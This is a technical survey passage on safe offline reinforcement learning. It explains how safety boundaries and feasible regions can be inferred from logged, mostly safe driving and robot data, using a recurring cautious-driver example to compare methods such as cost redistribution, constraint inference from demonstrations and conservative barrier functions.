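Suppose a feasible state has some recorded actions that lead straight to a crash and others that are safe. At τ = 0.9 and M = 25, the fitted V turns positive when more than about 26% of the recorded actions lead to the crash. At M = 1, it takes more than 90%. M has a similar effect on Q when an action's outcome is random, because Q is an ordinary average. An action with a 10% chance of an immediate crash has a Q of about +1.6 at M = 25 and about −0.8 at M = 1. This action is unsafe under the hard constraint, so the larger M gives the right answer here.

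This may explain why FISOR was too cautious in the obstacle test by Wang and Zhang. They point out that the zero level of FISOR's value function doesn't exactly match the true boundary, but discounting alone would have made the feasible region too large. Close to the obstacle, many recorded actions must have led into it, and the lopsided average would then make feasible states look infeasible. Zheng and colleagues found the same tendency in their navigation task, where the learned region shrank when they lowered τ.

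Recent methods try to extend the reach without relying on M. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* uses γ = 0.9995, but its simulator can also start runs close to the constraint, which is impossible with logged data. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) derives a discounted update whose exact solution still identifies the correct set of states, though the margins far from a violation can still be small.

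Chen and colleagues follow a recorded run for a random number of steps and take the highest h along the way, so in a single update a violation can affect a state many steps earlier. Separate parameters control how far ahead the method looks and how stable training is, whereas the usual update uses γ for both. The method needs long unbroken recordings, and it estimates how safe the recorded policy is, not the best one. Wang and Zhang's shrinking sets do not use M.

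### One stop label for a whole run

When a supervisor halts a run at the first unsafe step, the run gets only one label, at its end. In *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (August 2026), Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues show how to spread that label back over the run. They train a recurrent network, which reads a run step by step, to predict whether the run contains a violation. The cost of each step is how much the prediction rises at that step.

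Suppose the predictions for a run that ends in the wall are 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. The costs are 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3. The method adds the missing 0.1 to the last step, so the total matches the original label of 1. If a driver approaches too fast but brakes in time, the prediction rises and then falls, so the later steps get negative costs and the total for the run is zero.

Since the total cost of every run stays the same, so do each policy's expected total cost and the best policy within a given budget. Gelo and colleagues prove that this holds however bad the predictions are, so the proof doesn't show whether the costs are assigned to the right steps. A network that outputs random numbers would satisfy it too. The proof is for undiscounted sums. If a critic discounts later costs, moving a cost to an earlier step makes it count for more.

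They tested the method on simulated highway driving and on a robot arm that has to avoid a spherical hazard, with 5,000 runs for each. In the highway task, a step is unsafe if the car comes within 0.2 units of another vehicle. They compared the method with a critic trained on the raw stop labels and with a classifier that predicts whether a step belongs to an unsafe run and whether it is the step where the run stopped.

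In heatmaps of the learned critics on the highway, the critic trained on raw labels predicts almost no cost except at the final unsafe position, even when the car is already dangerously close to another. The classifier's area of predicted cost is slightly wider but fades quickly. With the redistributed costs, the predicted cost rises gradually as the car approaches traffic, and the high-cost areas extend back along its path.

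Gelo and colleagues report that violations fell roughly fivefold across the two tasks. On the highway, the reward didn't differ significantly from that of a policy trained without a safety constraint (p = 0.35), though so few training runs could easily miss a moderate loss. The researchers also trained three policies at each of five budgets and evaluated the one with the fewest violations. Someone who has only a log may be unable to tell which policy that is.

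The redistributed costs don't give a feasible region. FISOR's update treats any positive h as a violation, so a cost of 0.1 early in a run would make that state count as a violation. Gelo and colleagues also acknowledge that the predictor learns only what tends to come before a violation. If the reckless drivers in a log mostly drove at night, the predictor would assign a cost to darkness.

The paper's method needs no further input from the person who labels the runs. According to Gelo and colleagues, two earlier methods that also infer the cost of individual steps from coarse labels do need such input during training. *TraCeS* estimates how much each step contributed to a run's single yes-or-no label. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) splits runs into segments and treats the feedback on each segment as noisy labels for its steps.

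### Wrong labels

Supervisors sometimes react late or stop a run that was fine. Gelo and colleagues simulated such errors on the highway task by moving the stop labels up to 15 steps earlier or later, in multiples of five. In a separate test, they flipped the labels of 20% of the runs, removing the label from unsafe runs and adding one at a random step to safe runs. Violations rose more sharply with both comparison methods than with theirs, probably because their predictor learns from many runs at once, which averages out some of the errors.

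The feasible value function is much less forgiving. In the car's log, a stop label that comes 15 steps early at 10 m/s marks a violation 15 metres before the wall, although the car could still have stopped with 5 metres to spare. False alarms at random steps are worse. Suppose a faulty sensor marks a fraction p of all steps as violations, and the network averages over these marks because it can't predict them. For a car that is never in any danger, the update then gives

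V = p·M + (1−p)·(−(1−γ) + γ·V).

The solution is positive once p exceeds (1−γ)/(M+1−γ). At γ = 0.99 and M = 25, this is about one false mark in 2,500 steps. Above that rate, even a parked car counts as infeasible, because V measures the worst moment of a long future and a false mark becomes quite likely over hundreds of steps. With the same γ and M = 1, the limit is about one in 100. A longer reach requires cleaner labels, and at γ = 0.9995 and M = 25, the setting with the longest reach in the table, the limit is one in 50,000.

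Missed violations do less harm when M is large. If many crashes happen in nearly the same state, M = 25 keeps the average h there above zero as long as more than one crash in 26 is labelled. But a rare type of crash may have only one recorded example, and if that example is unlabelled, the learner has no label to learn that type from.

### What 200 labelled runs can certify

A supervisor who can't write a cost function or mark individual steps may still be able to say which of two short clips looks safer. In *Certified Safety Curation* (September 2026), Haroon and Fleming build a training set from such comparisons and from 200 runs, each labelled by whether its total cost exceeded the limit.

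The method trains a network on the comparisons to assign a safety value to each state, so that the values in the safer clip have the higher sum. A run's score is the average value of its states. The method then uses the 200 labels to decide how many of the highest-scoring runs to keep. It starts with the top 15% and tests whether the labelled runs among them rule out an unsafe share above 25%. If about 30 of the 200 labelled runs fall in this group, the test passes only if at most four of them are unsafe. Each time the test passes, the method tries a larger group, and it keeps the last group that passed. A new policy is then trained to imitate the selected runs.

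The guarantee is that the procedure will certify a group with more than 25% unsafe runs in at most 10% of random draws of the 200. It holds regardless of the quality of the scores, but if the scores are poor, the procedure usually certifies nothing.

The method issued a certificate on four of 15 DSRL tasks. On the other 11, it still trained a policy on a cautious, uncertified selection. Overall, 12 of the 15 policies stayed within the cost limit on average. Imitating only runs known to be safe also succeeded on 12 tasks, but that requires a label for every run. When CDT was trained on certified-size selections from the four certified tasks, it stayed within the limit in all 36 runs. When it was trained on the full log, it exceeded the limit by nearly 50% on the two navigation tasks among those four.

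A run counts as unsafe here only if its total cost is above 20 or 25, so a run with 20 unsafe steps can count as safe. The certificate also describes the data, not the policy. On the Swimmer speed task, 14.5% of the selected runs were unsafe, well below 25%, yet the policy's average cost was 59 against a limit of 20. A certificate is also weak evidence on a task where the method almost never issues one. On the Ant speed task, fewer than 1% of the draws produced a certificate, and all of those certificates were wrong.

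Haroon and Fleming also flipped up to 30% of the comparisons. The selections became less pure, particularly on Swimmer, but the rate of false certificates never went above 10%. The guarantee depends on the 200 labels, which stayed correct in these tests. If the labeller missed one unsafe run in five, the true limit behind a certified 25% would be about 31%.

The state values can't be used to locate the boundary, because the comparisons constrain only their sums over clips, and very different values for single states can fit equally well. Haroon and Fleming trained several networks whose rankings of whole runs agreed well, but on some tasks their rankings agreed poorly on which individual steps came highest.

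The certificate also does not cover states outside the log. The careful drivers' log would pass at once, because every labelled run in it is safe. The certificate would be correct, but the boundary could still be anywhere between the wall and the closest point where a driver began to brake.

Comparisons might still help with such a log. Someone who watches one car stop 5 metres from the wall and another stop 2 metres away can say the first looks safer, and a signed distance would rank them the same way. Haroon and Fleming generated all their comparisons from the benchmark's cost function, which gives both clips a cost of zero. Whether human comparisons would recover this ranking is therefore still untested.

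## What can safe examples alone prove about where the boundary lies?

Suppose a cautious driver always keeps the car at least v²/5 metres from the wall. At 10 m/s that is 20 metres, twice what full braking needs. Suppose also that the learner already knows the rule has the form d ≥ k·v² and only has to find k. The true value is 0.1, but every recorded state satisfies the rule for any k from 0 to 0.2. At 10 m/s the boundary could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 20 metres from the wall, and the log contains no evidence for 10 metres over any other distance in that range.

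A car that needs k·v² metres to stop brakes at 1/(2k) m/s², so each k corresponds to a braking strength. The cautious driver can always stop in time by braking at 2.5 m/s². If the driver never brakes harder than that, the log is consistent with a maximum of 3 m/s² or 30 m/s². We can rule out 30 only because we know from outside the log that no ordinary car brakes that hard. The two near misses discussed earlier, which ended 5 and 2 metres from the wall, were enough to locate the boundary because both drivers braked as hard as they could.

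More driving of the same kind barely narrows the range. After a hundred approaches the smallest recorded value of d/v² might be 0.204, and after ten thousand it might be 0.2001. At 10 m/s, that shrinks the range from 0–20.4 metres to 0–20.01 metres. The extra data gives a more precise measure of the driver's habit, but the lower end stays at zero.

A safe run with later braking would lower the upper bound on k. If another driver brakes 15 metres from the wall at 10 m/s and stops in time, k can't exceed 0.15. Raising the lower bound requires a failure. If a car brakes fully 8 metres from the wall at the same speed and still hits it, k must be above 0.08. Without further assumptions, safe runs can prove that a state is feasible but not that one is infeasible.

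Bayesian statistics gives the same answer. Suppose an engineer starts out thinking that every k between 0 and 0.4 is equally likely. If the driver keeps a distance of v²/5 regardless of what the brakes can do, the log is equally probable under every k up to 0.2 and impossible under any larger one. The engineer should then consider every k between 0 and 0.2 equally likely, however many runs the log contains. The engineer can learn more about k from the log only by assuming that the driver would have behaved differently with different brakes.

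### Learning a set from its members

Theorists studied this problem in the 1960s by asking how anyone could learn a language from examples. *Language Identification in the Limit* (E. Mark Gold, 1967) treats a language as a set of strings. A learner receives strings one at a time and guesses after each one which language, out of a known family, they come from. It succeeds if it eventually settles on a correct guess and never changes it. *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) describes the two kinds of input that Gold compared. A text contains only strings in the language and eventually includes every one of them. An informant covers all possible strings and labels each one as inside or outside the language. For the car, the strings are states and the language is the feasible region.

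Gold proved that no learner can identify every language in a family from texts if the family contains every finite language and at least one infinite one. Suppose a learner can identify all the finite languages. We can show it one string from the infinite language repeatedly until it guesses the language that contains only that string. Then we add a second string and repeat both until it guesses the language with those two, and so on. The sequence eventually contains every string of the infinite language, so it is a valid text for that language, but the learner never stops changing its guess.

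If a feasible region can have any shape, safe examples alone can't show where its boundary lies. The recorded states might be the whole region, or there might be one more feasible state, or infinitely many more. A neural network can represent nearly any of these regions, so its flexibility doesn't help determine which one is correct.

In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out which families of languages a learner can identify from texts, provided that a program can decide membership in each language. Every language L in the family needs a tell-tale, a finite set of strings from L that no proper subset of L in the family contains in full. There must also be a procedure that lists these strings. Once the tell-tale has appeared, the learner can guess L without risking that the true language is a smaller one inside it. *The Synthesis of Language Learners* calls the underlying condition the subset principle.

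The braking rules satisfy this condition if k can only be a multiple of 0.01. For k = 0.10, the single state of 10.5 metres at 10 m/s is a tell-tale, because the next smaller region, with k = 0.11, requires 11 metres. A learner that always guesses the smallest region containing all the examples would settle on 0.10 once it saw such a state.

The cautious driver's log never contains a state between 10 and 20 metres at 10 m/s. Gold's definition requires a text to contain every member of the set eventually, so this log is a text for a different set, d ≥ v²/5, which the learner correctly identifies.

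Choosing the smallest consistent set still makes sense when all the examples are positive, because a recorded state outside the set will reveal that it is too small, but every safe example will fit a set that is too large. The smallest set also contains no falsely safe states, as long as the true region belongs to the family and every recorded state is feasible. One takeover recorded at 8 metres and 10 m/s breaks the second condition, so the smallest set then has to include an infeasible state. For the cautious driver's log, the rule gives k = 0.2 and needlessly excludes 10 metres of road at 10 m/s. A flat critic does the opposite, behaving roughly as if k were zero.

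Johnson (2004) describes how cognitive scientists have used Gold's theorem to argue that children must have an innate ability that keeps them from adopting too permissive a grammar, although views differ on what the theorem shows. A learner of feasible regions also needs more than safe examples, so researchers have tried adding assumptions about the form of the safety rule and the demonstrator's goals.

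### Averages of safe behaviour

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the cost of each step is a weighted sum of known features of that step, such as speed or distance to the next car. The weights and the cost limits are unknown. The paper summarises each demonstrator's policy by its feature expectations, the average discounted total of each feature over a run.

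Their first theorem is that a policy is safe if its feature expectations are a weighted average of those of safe demonstrators. The proof requires only that the cost be linear in the features. If one driver's expected cost is 2 and another's is 4, a policy with feature expectations halfway between theirs has an expected cost of 3, so if both drivers are below the limit, the policy is too. The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the demonstrators' feature expectations.

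The hull averages policies, not positions. Suppose one driver passes a tree on the left and another passes it on the right. A policy halfway between them takes one of the two routes at random, which is safe. But if lateral position were the only feature, driving straight into the tree would have the same average position as this random choice, and the method would accept it. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because the penalty for hitting a tree isn't a weighted sum of lateral positions. The designer has to add a feature that marks the tree. In Lindner and colleagues' driving experiment, the features included indicators for crashing and for leaving the street, so people had already told the learner which events might matter.

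For systems with finitely many states and actions, the designer can avoid this problem by using how often the policy takes each action in each state as the features. Any cost function is then linear in those features. However, the cautious driver never enters states closer than v²/5, so its features for those states are all zero, and any average of them is also zero. The theorem therefore certifies only policies that also stay out of those states, which is the smallest consistent set again.

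A corollary shows that no method can guarantee the safety of policies outside the hull without further assumptions. For any such policy, there are rewards and costs under which it is unsafe even though all the demonstrators behaved optimally. So even perfect driving can't show that the policy is safe if the learner doesn't know what the drivers wanted. The hull can also exclude policies that look more careful than the recorded ones. If the drivers all spent between 2 and 6 seconds per run near the wall, a policy that spends no time there lies outside the hull. Its safety isn't guaranteed, because the demonstrations alone don't show that less time is safer.

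Under stronger assumptions, the hull eventually grows large enough that the expected loss of reward on a new task goes to zero. Rewards must also be linear, each demonstrator must be exactly optimal, and new tasks must come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. The set of safe feature expectations is a shape with flat sides and corners, optimal policies are at the corners, and each corner that matters eventually appears in the demonstrations. For a shape with ten corners, the theorem guarantees that about 1,060 demonstrations bring the chance of losing any reward down to 5%. Another theorem allows imperfect demonstrators, provided that they choose every safe policy with some positive probability and better ones exponentially more often.

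The cautious driver satisfies neither version. This driver's data lie inside the shape, well away from the corner that full braking would reach, and the driver has zero probability of braking late. Data from a thousand similar drivers would only fill the same part of the interior.

Lindner and colleagues tested their method on a simulated road intersection, using demonstrations optimised for different rewards under the true constraints. With about 200 demonstrations, the method earned high rewards, and every policy it found inside the hull was safe. Sometimes the optimiser found no such policy, and the car stood still before the intersection. The method still worked in a test where the demonstrators only turned left or right and the new task was to go straight. These demonstrators went as far as the constraints allowed whenever that increased their reward, so the experiment gives little indication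 of how the method would do with cautious ones.

### Faster routes that nobody took

If the learner knows what the demonstrator wanted, a route the demonstrator never took can be evidence of a constraint. Someone who walks around an empty patch of floor every day, although the straight line is shorter, probably has a reason. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) turn this idea into a method in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*. They assume that the learner knows the demonstrator's cost function, the system's dynamics, the control limits, and the start and goal of each task. They also assume at first that each demonstration is optimal. Any lower-cost route that obeys all the known constraints must then break the unknown one, or the demonstrator would have taken it.

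The method samples such lower-cost routes and divides the space into cells. It looks for ways to mark cells as safe or unsafe so that every cell on a demonstrated route is safe and every lower-cost route contains at least one unsafe cell. To test whether a cell must be unsafe, it marks that cell safe and checks whether any consistent marking remains. If none does, the cell is unsafe.

Chou and colleagues demonstrate the gain on a five-by-five grid with a U-shaped forbidden area, where the task is to take the shortest allowed path. Before any data, there are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible forbidden areas. The table shows how many remain.

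| Demonstrations | Using safe routes only | Using shorter routes as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

The middle column follows from the logic of positive examples. Four demonstrations leave eight squares unvisited, and each can be safe or forbidden, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possibilities. The shorter routes reduce these to three. No further demonstration can distinguish between those three, because no task has a shorter route that passes through only one of the two uncertain squares.

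The main theorem limits what the method can learn even from perfect demonstrators. If the system moves at most Δx per time step, the method can prove a state unsafe only if it lies within Δx of the edge of the unsafe set. To prove a particular state unsafe, the learner needs a lower-cost route than the demonstrated one, with every other state on it known to be safe, and such a route can enter the unsafe set for only a single step. This restriction is mild if the goal is only to find the edge. But the cost function can also make parts of the edge impossible to detect. If the demonstrator minimises path length and walks straight along a wall, no shorter path exists, so the method learns nothing about the wall there.

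Now suppose the demonstrator is a cautious driver who starts 50 metres from the wall at the car's speed limit of 10 m/s and has to stop at the wall as soon as possible. The learner is given the car's maximum braking rate of 5 m/s² and has to find out whether some further rule keeps cars away from the wall. If the driver starts braking b metres from the wall and brakes at a constant rate, the run takes 5 + b/10 seconds. The cautious driver brakes at 20 metres and takes 7 seconds, whereas braking fully at 10 metres would take 6. A learner that assumes optimal driving concludes that every run shorter than 7 seconds must break a rule, and it infers the rule d ≥ v²/5, where d is the distance to the wall and v is the speed. This rule reflects only the driver's habit, but the learner treats the states it excludes as proven unsafe.

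Chou and colleagues' method can allow for demonstrators whose cost is up to a fraction δ above the best possible. The learner then treats a run as unsafe only if it takes less than 7/(1+δ) seconds. With δ = 0.1 the threshold is 6.36 seconds, and the learner still wrongly excludes braking at less than 13.6 metres. With δ = 0.2 the threshold is 5.83 seconds, which no car with these brakes can achieve, so the learner infers no false rule, but it can't rule one out either. The smallest δ that avoids the mistake is 1/6, because this driver took 1/6 longer than necessary, and the log doesn't contain that number.

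They tried a version of this with people in a driving simulator. They treated routes with less than 90% of the demonstrated route's cost as certainly unsafe. Between 90% and 100%, the assigned probability of being unsafe fell steadily to zero. The error was the largest in their experiments, but the method still recovered a rough outline of the obstacle.

### How likely was it that nobody would go there?

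Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace the perfect demonstrator with a noisy one. The probability that the demonstrator takes a route ξ with total reward R(ξ) is

P(ξ) = exp(β·R(ξ)) / Z

if the route breaks no constraint, and zero otherwise. A large β describes someone who nearly always picks the best route, and β = 0 describes someone who picks at random. Z is the sum of exp(β·R) over all permitted routes, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

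Forbidding some routes makes Z smaller and every remaining route more probable. If the forbidden routes had a total probability of p, the probability of each remaining route rises by a factor of 1/(1−p), and the joint probability of N recorded routes rises by a factor of 1/(1−p)^N. The best explanation of the data is therefore the constraint that removes the most probability without forbidding any route that a demonstrator took.

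Suppose the model predicts that a noisy driver with no extra rule would brake between 10 and 20 metres in 30% of runs from 10 m/s. If this never happens in 20 runs, a rule against braking in that range makes the log about 1,250 times more probable. With 100 runs, the factor exceeds a quadrillion. Here more data does narrow the range of possible boundaries, but for a cautious driver the inferred boundary settles at 20 metres with very high confidence. The 30% figure came from the assumed reward and β, whereas this driver never intended to brake that late.

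Scobee and Sastry point out that if the learner may forbid any combination of states and actions, the best fit always comes from forbidding everything the demonstrators didn't do. Maximum likelihood thus leads again to the smallest consistent set. They avoid this by adding one simple constraint at a time, on a single state, action or feature, and stopping when the next one barely improves the fit. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the same trade-off between fit and the extent of the constraints as a penalty on the size of the constraint set, with a weight that the designer chooses.

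Their theorem shows that after choosing i constraints, this one-at-a-time procedure has removed at least a share 1 − ((i−1)/i)^i of the probability that the best possible set of i constraints would remove. This guaranteed share is 75% for two constraints and never falls below about 63%. The procedure therefore finds a good explanation of why certain routes are missing, but that explanation can still be wrong.

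In a simulated nine-by-nine grid, a looser stopping rule led to more false constraints. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very loose rule, the model matched the recorded behaviour closely even though many of its constraints were false. It also missed a real constraint, a ban on diagonal moves up and to the left. Those moves were so useless for the task that nobody would have made them even if they were allowed, so their absence from the demonstrations was not evidence of a ban.

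Scobee and Sastry also analysed recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The method found the obstacle but also wrongly marked three other cells. They had estimated the reward from people crossing the same space without the obstacle, which is a sensible way to separate habits from constraints. But this can't measure the extra room people give an obstacle, because that habit only appears when the obstacle is there.

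A demonstrator's caution can also come from the reward. A driver who dislikes hard braking will brake at 20 metres even if no rule requires it. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations, and that methods generally avoid this ambiguity by assuming that the learner observes the reward. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still uses the noisy demonstrator, building on the same exponential formula.

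### The wall or the boundary?

A safe driver avoids the wall and every state from which hitting it is inevitable. Methods that infer constraints from demonstrations usually aim to recover the wall. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that, under ideal conditions, these methods recover the larger set, which contains both the violations and the states that inevitably lead to them. Control theorists call this set the backward reachable tube.

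Their lemma shows why demonstrations can't separate the two sets. Suppose two drivers maximise the same reward, but one must never hit the wall and the other must never enter an infeasible state, meaning one from which hitting the wall is inevitable. The first driver has to avoid every infeasible state to be sure of never hitting the wall, and the second never hits it because he avoids those states. The two drivers therefore have the same options and make the same choices.

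The theorem then considers one round of a method that compares a demonstrator with a learner. The learner starts without any constraint, and a classifier looks for states that the learner visits and the demonstrator avoids. With unlimited data, the classifier's best score for a state s is

c(s) = log(ρ_L(s)/ρ_E(s)),

where ρ_L and ρ_E are the frequencies with which the learner and the expert demonstrator visit the state. Both receive a bonus for varied behaviour. The learner therefore visits every state at least occasionally, and the demonstrator visits every feasible one. In infeasible states ρ_E is zero and the score is infinite, while in feasible states the score is finite. The states with infinite scores are exactly the infeasible ones.

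That would be ideal here because it yields the boundary from safe data alone, but it relies on a demonstrator who visits every feasible state. The cautious driver never visits the states between 10 and 20 metres at 10 m/s, so those states also get infinite scores, and the learned boundary is at 20 metres. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that full coverage is hard to guarantee in practice and suggest pooling demonstrations from many tasks. Pooling helps if different tasks take people to different places, but not if everyone keeps the same margin in every task.

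They tested the result on a simulated car that has to get past a round obstacle. An agile version could change its speed and direction quickly, and a sluggish one had less than half as much control. For each version, they trained demonstrators on about 200 combinations of start and goal. The demonstrators knew where the obstacle was. The set inferred from the agile car closely matched the obstacle itself. The set inferred from the sluggish car was larger and resembled the infeasible region they had computed separately with a grid. They attribute the remaining errors to places the demonstrators rarely visited.

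The inferred set therefore depends on the vehicle as well as the obstacle. A truck that can brake at only 2.5 m/s² has to stay v²/5 from the wall, while a cautious car driver may keep the same distance by choice. Their logs can contain the same distances, speeds and braking, so a learner would infer the same boundary from both. That boundary would be right for the truck but twice as far from the wall as necessary for the car.

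Qadri and colleagues work out what happens when a designer transfers a constraint to another machine. A constraint from a sluggish system makes an agile one needlessly cautious. When the constraint goes from an agile system to a sluggish one, a planner that also accounts for the sluggish system's dynamics stays safe, though it may avoid more states than necessary. A simple gate doesn't provide this protection. If the truck used the car's boundary to decide when to brake, it would start braking 10 metres from the wall at 10 m/s, when it needs 20 metres to stop. To recover the obstacle itself, they propose collecting demonstrations from systems with different dynamics and keeping only the states that every inferred set contains.

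### No violations in n runs

A log without violations can be used to bound how often violations happen. Suppose each run independently ends in a violation with probability p. The chance of n clean runs in a row is (1−p)^n, which drops to 5% at p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This is about 3/n because ln 0.05 is close to −3. So n clean runs give 95% confidence that the violation rate is below about 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented this rule of three in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it for n above 30 to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. At n = 10 the rule gives 30% and the exact bound is 26%, while at n = 300 both give 1%.

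The bound requires independent runs. A run of 100 time steps counts as only one trial, because a driver who is safe at one moment will usually still be safe a tenth of a second later. The bound also requires an unfiltered log. If someone has deleted the violations, as Xue and colleagues did for their experiment, the number of clean runs gives no information about the violation rate. If a supervisor sometimes intervened, the bound applies to the driver and supervisor together.

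A designer who needs a single estimate for p, such as an average risk for a cost calculation, also needs a prior. After 300 clean runs, a uniform prior gives an average estimate of 0.33%, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives 0.17%, although both are meant to be neutral. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that analysts should use a prior that reflects what they actually know. They also warn that using the upper 95% bound in later calculations to be conservative can backfire. For example, a planner that overstates the risk of one route may choose another that is more dangerous.

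The bound applies only to the policy that produced the log. Suppose 10,000 clean runs include 100 in which the driver braked between 10 and 12 metres from the wall at 10 m/s. The upper bound on the violation rate is 0.03% for the recorded mix of behaviour. For a new policy that always brakes that late, only those 100 runs count, so the bound rises to 3%. The cautious driver's log contains no such runs, so it gives no bound for the late-braking policy, however many clean runs it holds.

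## What happens when unfamiliar states are treated as unsafe?

The cautious driver's log contains no state closer to the wall than v²/5 metres. The most common fix for a flat critic is to treat every state outside the log as unsafe. At 10 m/s the car needs 10 metres to stop, so this is correct when the car is 8 metres from the wall but wrong when it is 15 metres away. Nothing in the log distinguishes these two states, so a designer who chooses this fix accepts that some safe states will be excluded in order to have fewer unsafe states classified as safe.

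### Penalties on unfamiliar actions

The idea comes from methods that maximise reward. An offline learner tends to overrate actions that are missing from its data, and Conservative Q-learning (CQL, 2020) counters this by lowering the predicted reward of such actions during training. In 2022 Xu, Zhan and Zhu applied this to cost in Constraints Penalized Q-learning (CPQ), one of the methods that Xue and colleagues tested on violation-free logs. CPQ raises the predicted cost of unfamiliar actions so that they look unsafe, and uses the cost critic to screen actions while the policy learns.

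The cautious driver's log shows coasting and gentle braking. A critic of this kind would give a high cost to accelerating towards the wall, as the designer wants, but also to full braking, which saves the car in an emergency.

CPQ's penalty made the policy useless on some tasks and left it unsafe on others. Wang and Zhang ran CPQ on 17 benchmark tasks whose logs contain violations. On the nine driving tasks, its cost never exceeded 16% of the limit, but its reward was always slightly negative. On the eight tasks with simple robots, its cost averaged 3.1 times the limit and reached 13.7 times on one task. On Xue and colleagues' violation-free logs, CPQ had the highest average cost of the existing methods tested.

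One likely reason is that training applies the penalty in recorded states. Once the policy drifts into a state outside the log, the critic must extrapolate the value of every action there. *V-OCBF* (Tayal, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) adds that large artificial costs can distort the critic's values and make it generalise worse.

### Raising the barrier around the log

Tabbara and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, penalise unfamiliar states instead of unfamiliar actions. They train a barrier function B that should be negative inside the safe set. The ordinary parts of their loss push B below zero at recorded safe states and above zero at recorded unsafe ones, and limit how fast B may rise along a safe run. To these they add

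L_c = w · average over recorded safe states of τ·ln Σ exp(−B(x′_v)/τ).

For each recorded safe state, the method draws several actions v at random, and a learned dynamics model predicts the next state x′_v for each. The sum is over these actions. The expression after "of" is a soft maximum. When τ is small, it is close to the largest value of −B among the predicted states, which belongs to the state that looks safest. Minimising it raises B at the predicted states, most strongly where B is lowest. If two predicted states have B = −3 and B = −1 and τ is 1, the first receives 88% of the gradient.

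When a predicted state lies among the recorded safe ones, the ordinary terms bring B back below zero, but nothing does so outside the log. For example, a car at 20 metres and 10 m/s that coasts for a tenth of a second reaches 19 metres at the same speed, a state the cautious driver never entered. Training raises B there, so a filter that enforces the barrier condition starts to brake before the car arrives.

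CQL's original penalty has a second part that makes recorded actions look better. If copied directly, it would lower B at the recorded next state and make that state look safer than its label justifies. Tabbara and Sibai block this part from changing the network, so that the labels determine B at recorded states. When they left it active in a test, the filters generally did worse.

They compared the conservative barrier with an ordinary neural barrier, trained with the same settings but without the extra term. In a simple navigation task where the controller knows its position, there were no collisions with either barrier, and the controller reached the goal in about 93% of runs with each. When the controller saw only images, collisions fell from 14% with the ordinary barrier to 1.3% with the conservative one, and success rose from 60% to 79%. On the Swimmer speed task, the ordinary barrier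 was worse than no filter. Averaged over five controllers, the cost was 1.49 times the limit without a filter, 2.34 times with the ordinary barrier and 0.59 times with the conservative one. The conservative barrier lowered the average reward only from 0.32 to 0.30.

These logs contained both safe and unsafe runs, so the penalty only had to correct the barrier between and beyond the labelled safe and unsafe examples. Tabbara and Sibai also report that they had to tune w and τ before the barrier classified unfamiliar states well. A designer whose log contains no violations has no unsafe examples to tune against. The method also has no formal guarantee.

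### A simulated car that jumps to safety

A filter can also learn from simulated runs. A world model is a learned simulator that compresses camera images into a short list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts how an action changes it. A safety critic can then train on predicted runs without interacting with the real system.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example of how this fails. A simulated car moves at constant speed and can only steer to avoid a grey circle and a purple rectangle. The log doesn't show what happens when a car enters the rectangle. When the world model predicts a run into the rectangle, the car in the prediction jumps to a safe place. A critic trained on such runs learns that driving into the rectangle is harmless.

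Their method, UNISafe, adds unreliable predictions to the definition of failure. It replaces the constraint function with

h̃ = max{h(z), κ·(u − ε)},

where z is the latent state, u measures how uncertain the last prediction was, ε is a threshold and κ is a positive constant. The result is positive if the state is a known violation or if u exceeds ε. UNISafe then applies the usual discounted update, and the uncertain predictions provide the positive values that a log without violations lacks. The critic marks the earlier states from which the system can't avoid an uncertain prediction, and the filter can steer away in time.

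To obtain u, Seo and colleagues train several small networks (ten for the car, five for a robot arm) to predict the next latent state. Each network starts from different random weights and outputs a forecast with a mean and a spread. The networks tend to agree where the log has plenty of data and to disagree elsewhere. The uncertainty is

u = H(pooled forecast) − average H(individual forecasts),

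where H, the Rényi entropy, grows with the spread of a forecast. The subtraction removes randomness that more data couldn't reduce. Suppose two networks forecast positions one metre apart. If both allow for an error of about a metre, as they might on a bumpy road, u is only 0.12. If both allow for ten centimetres, u is 0.69, because two confident forecasts contradict each other.

In the first test, a car must not stray more than 0.6 metres from a centre line. The log contains 1,000 safe runs and no failures. Seo and colleagues computed the true boundary on a grid and compared several measures of unfamiliarity. Density here means how common a state, or a state with its action, is in the log.

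| Measure of unfamiliarity | Safe states accepted | Unsafe states rejected | Runs that stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement (u) | 93% | 95% | 97% |
| Same, threshold 0.3 higher | 98% | 43% | – |
| Same, threshold 0.3 lower | 85% | 96% | – |
| Density of state and action | 98% | 87% | 77% |
| Density of state alone | 99% | 56% | 64% |

The density of the state alone misses 44% of the unsafe states because the world model makes the car jump to a safe place, where the predicted state looks ordinary. Only the transition is unusual, so the measure has to include the action.

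These are good results for a log with no failures, but they depend on how the demonstrator behaved. In a related test with a round obstacle, the demonstrator knew the true boundary. It acted at random until it reached the boundary and then took only safe actions, so the logged states extended close to the edge of the feasible region. But the cautious driver turns back at 20 metres, so the same procedure would put the boundary there.

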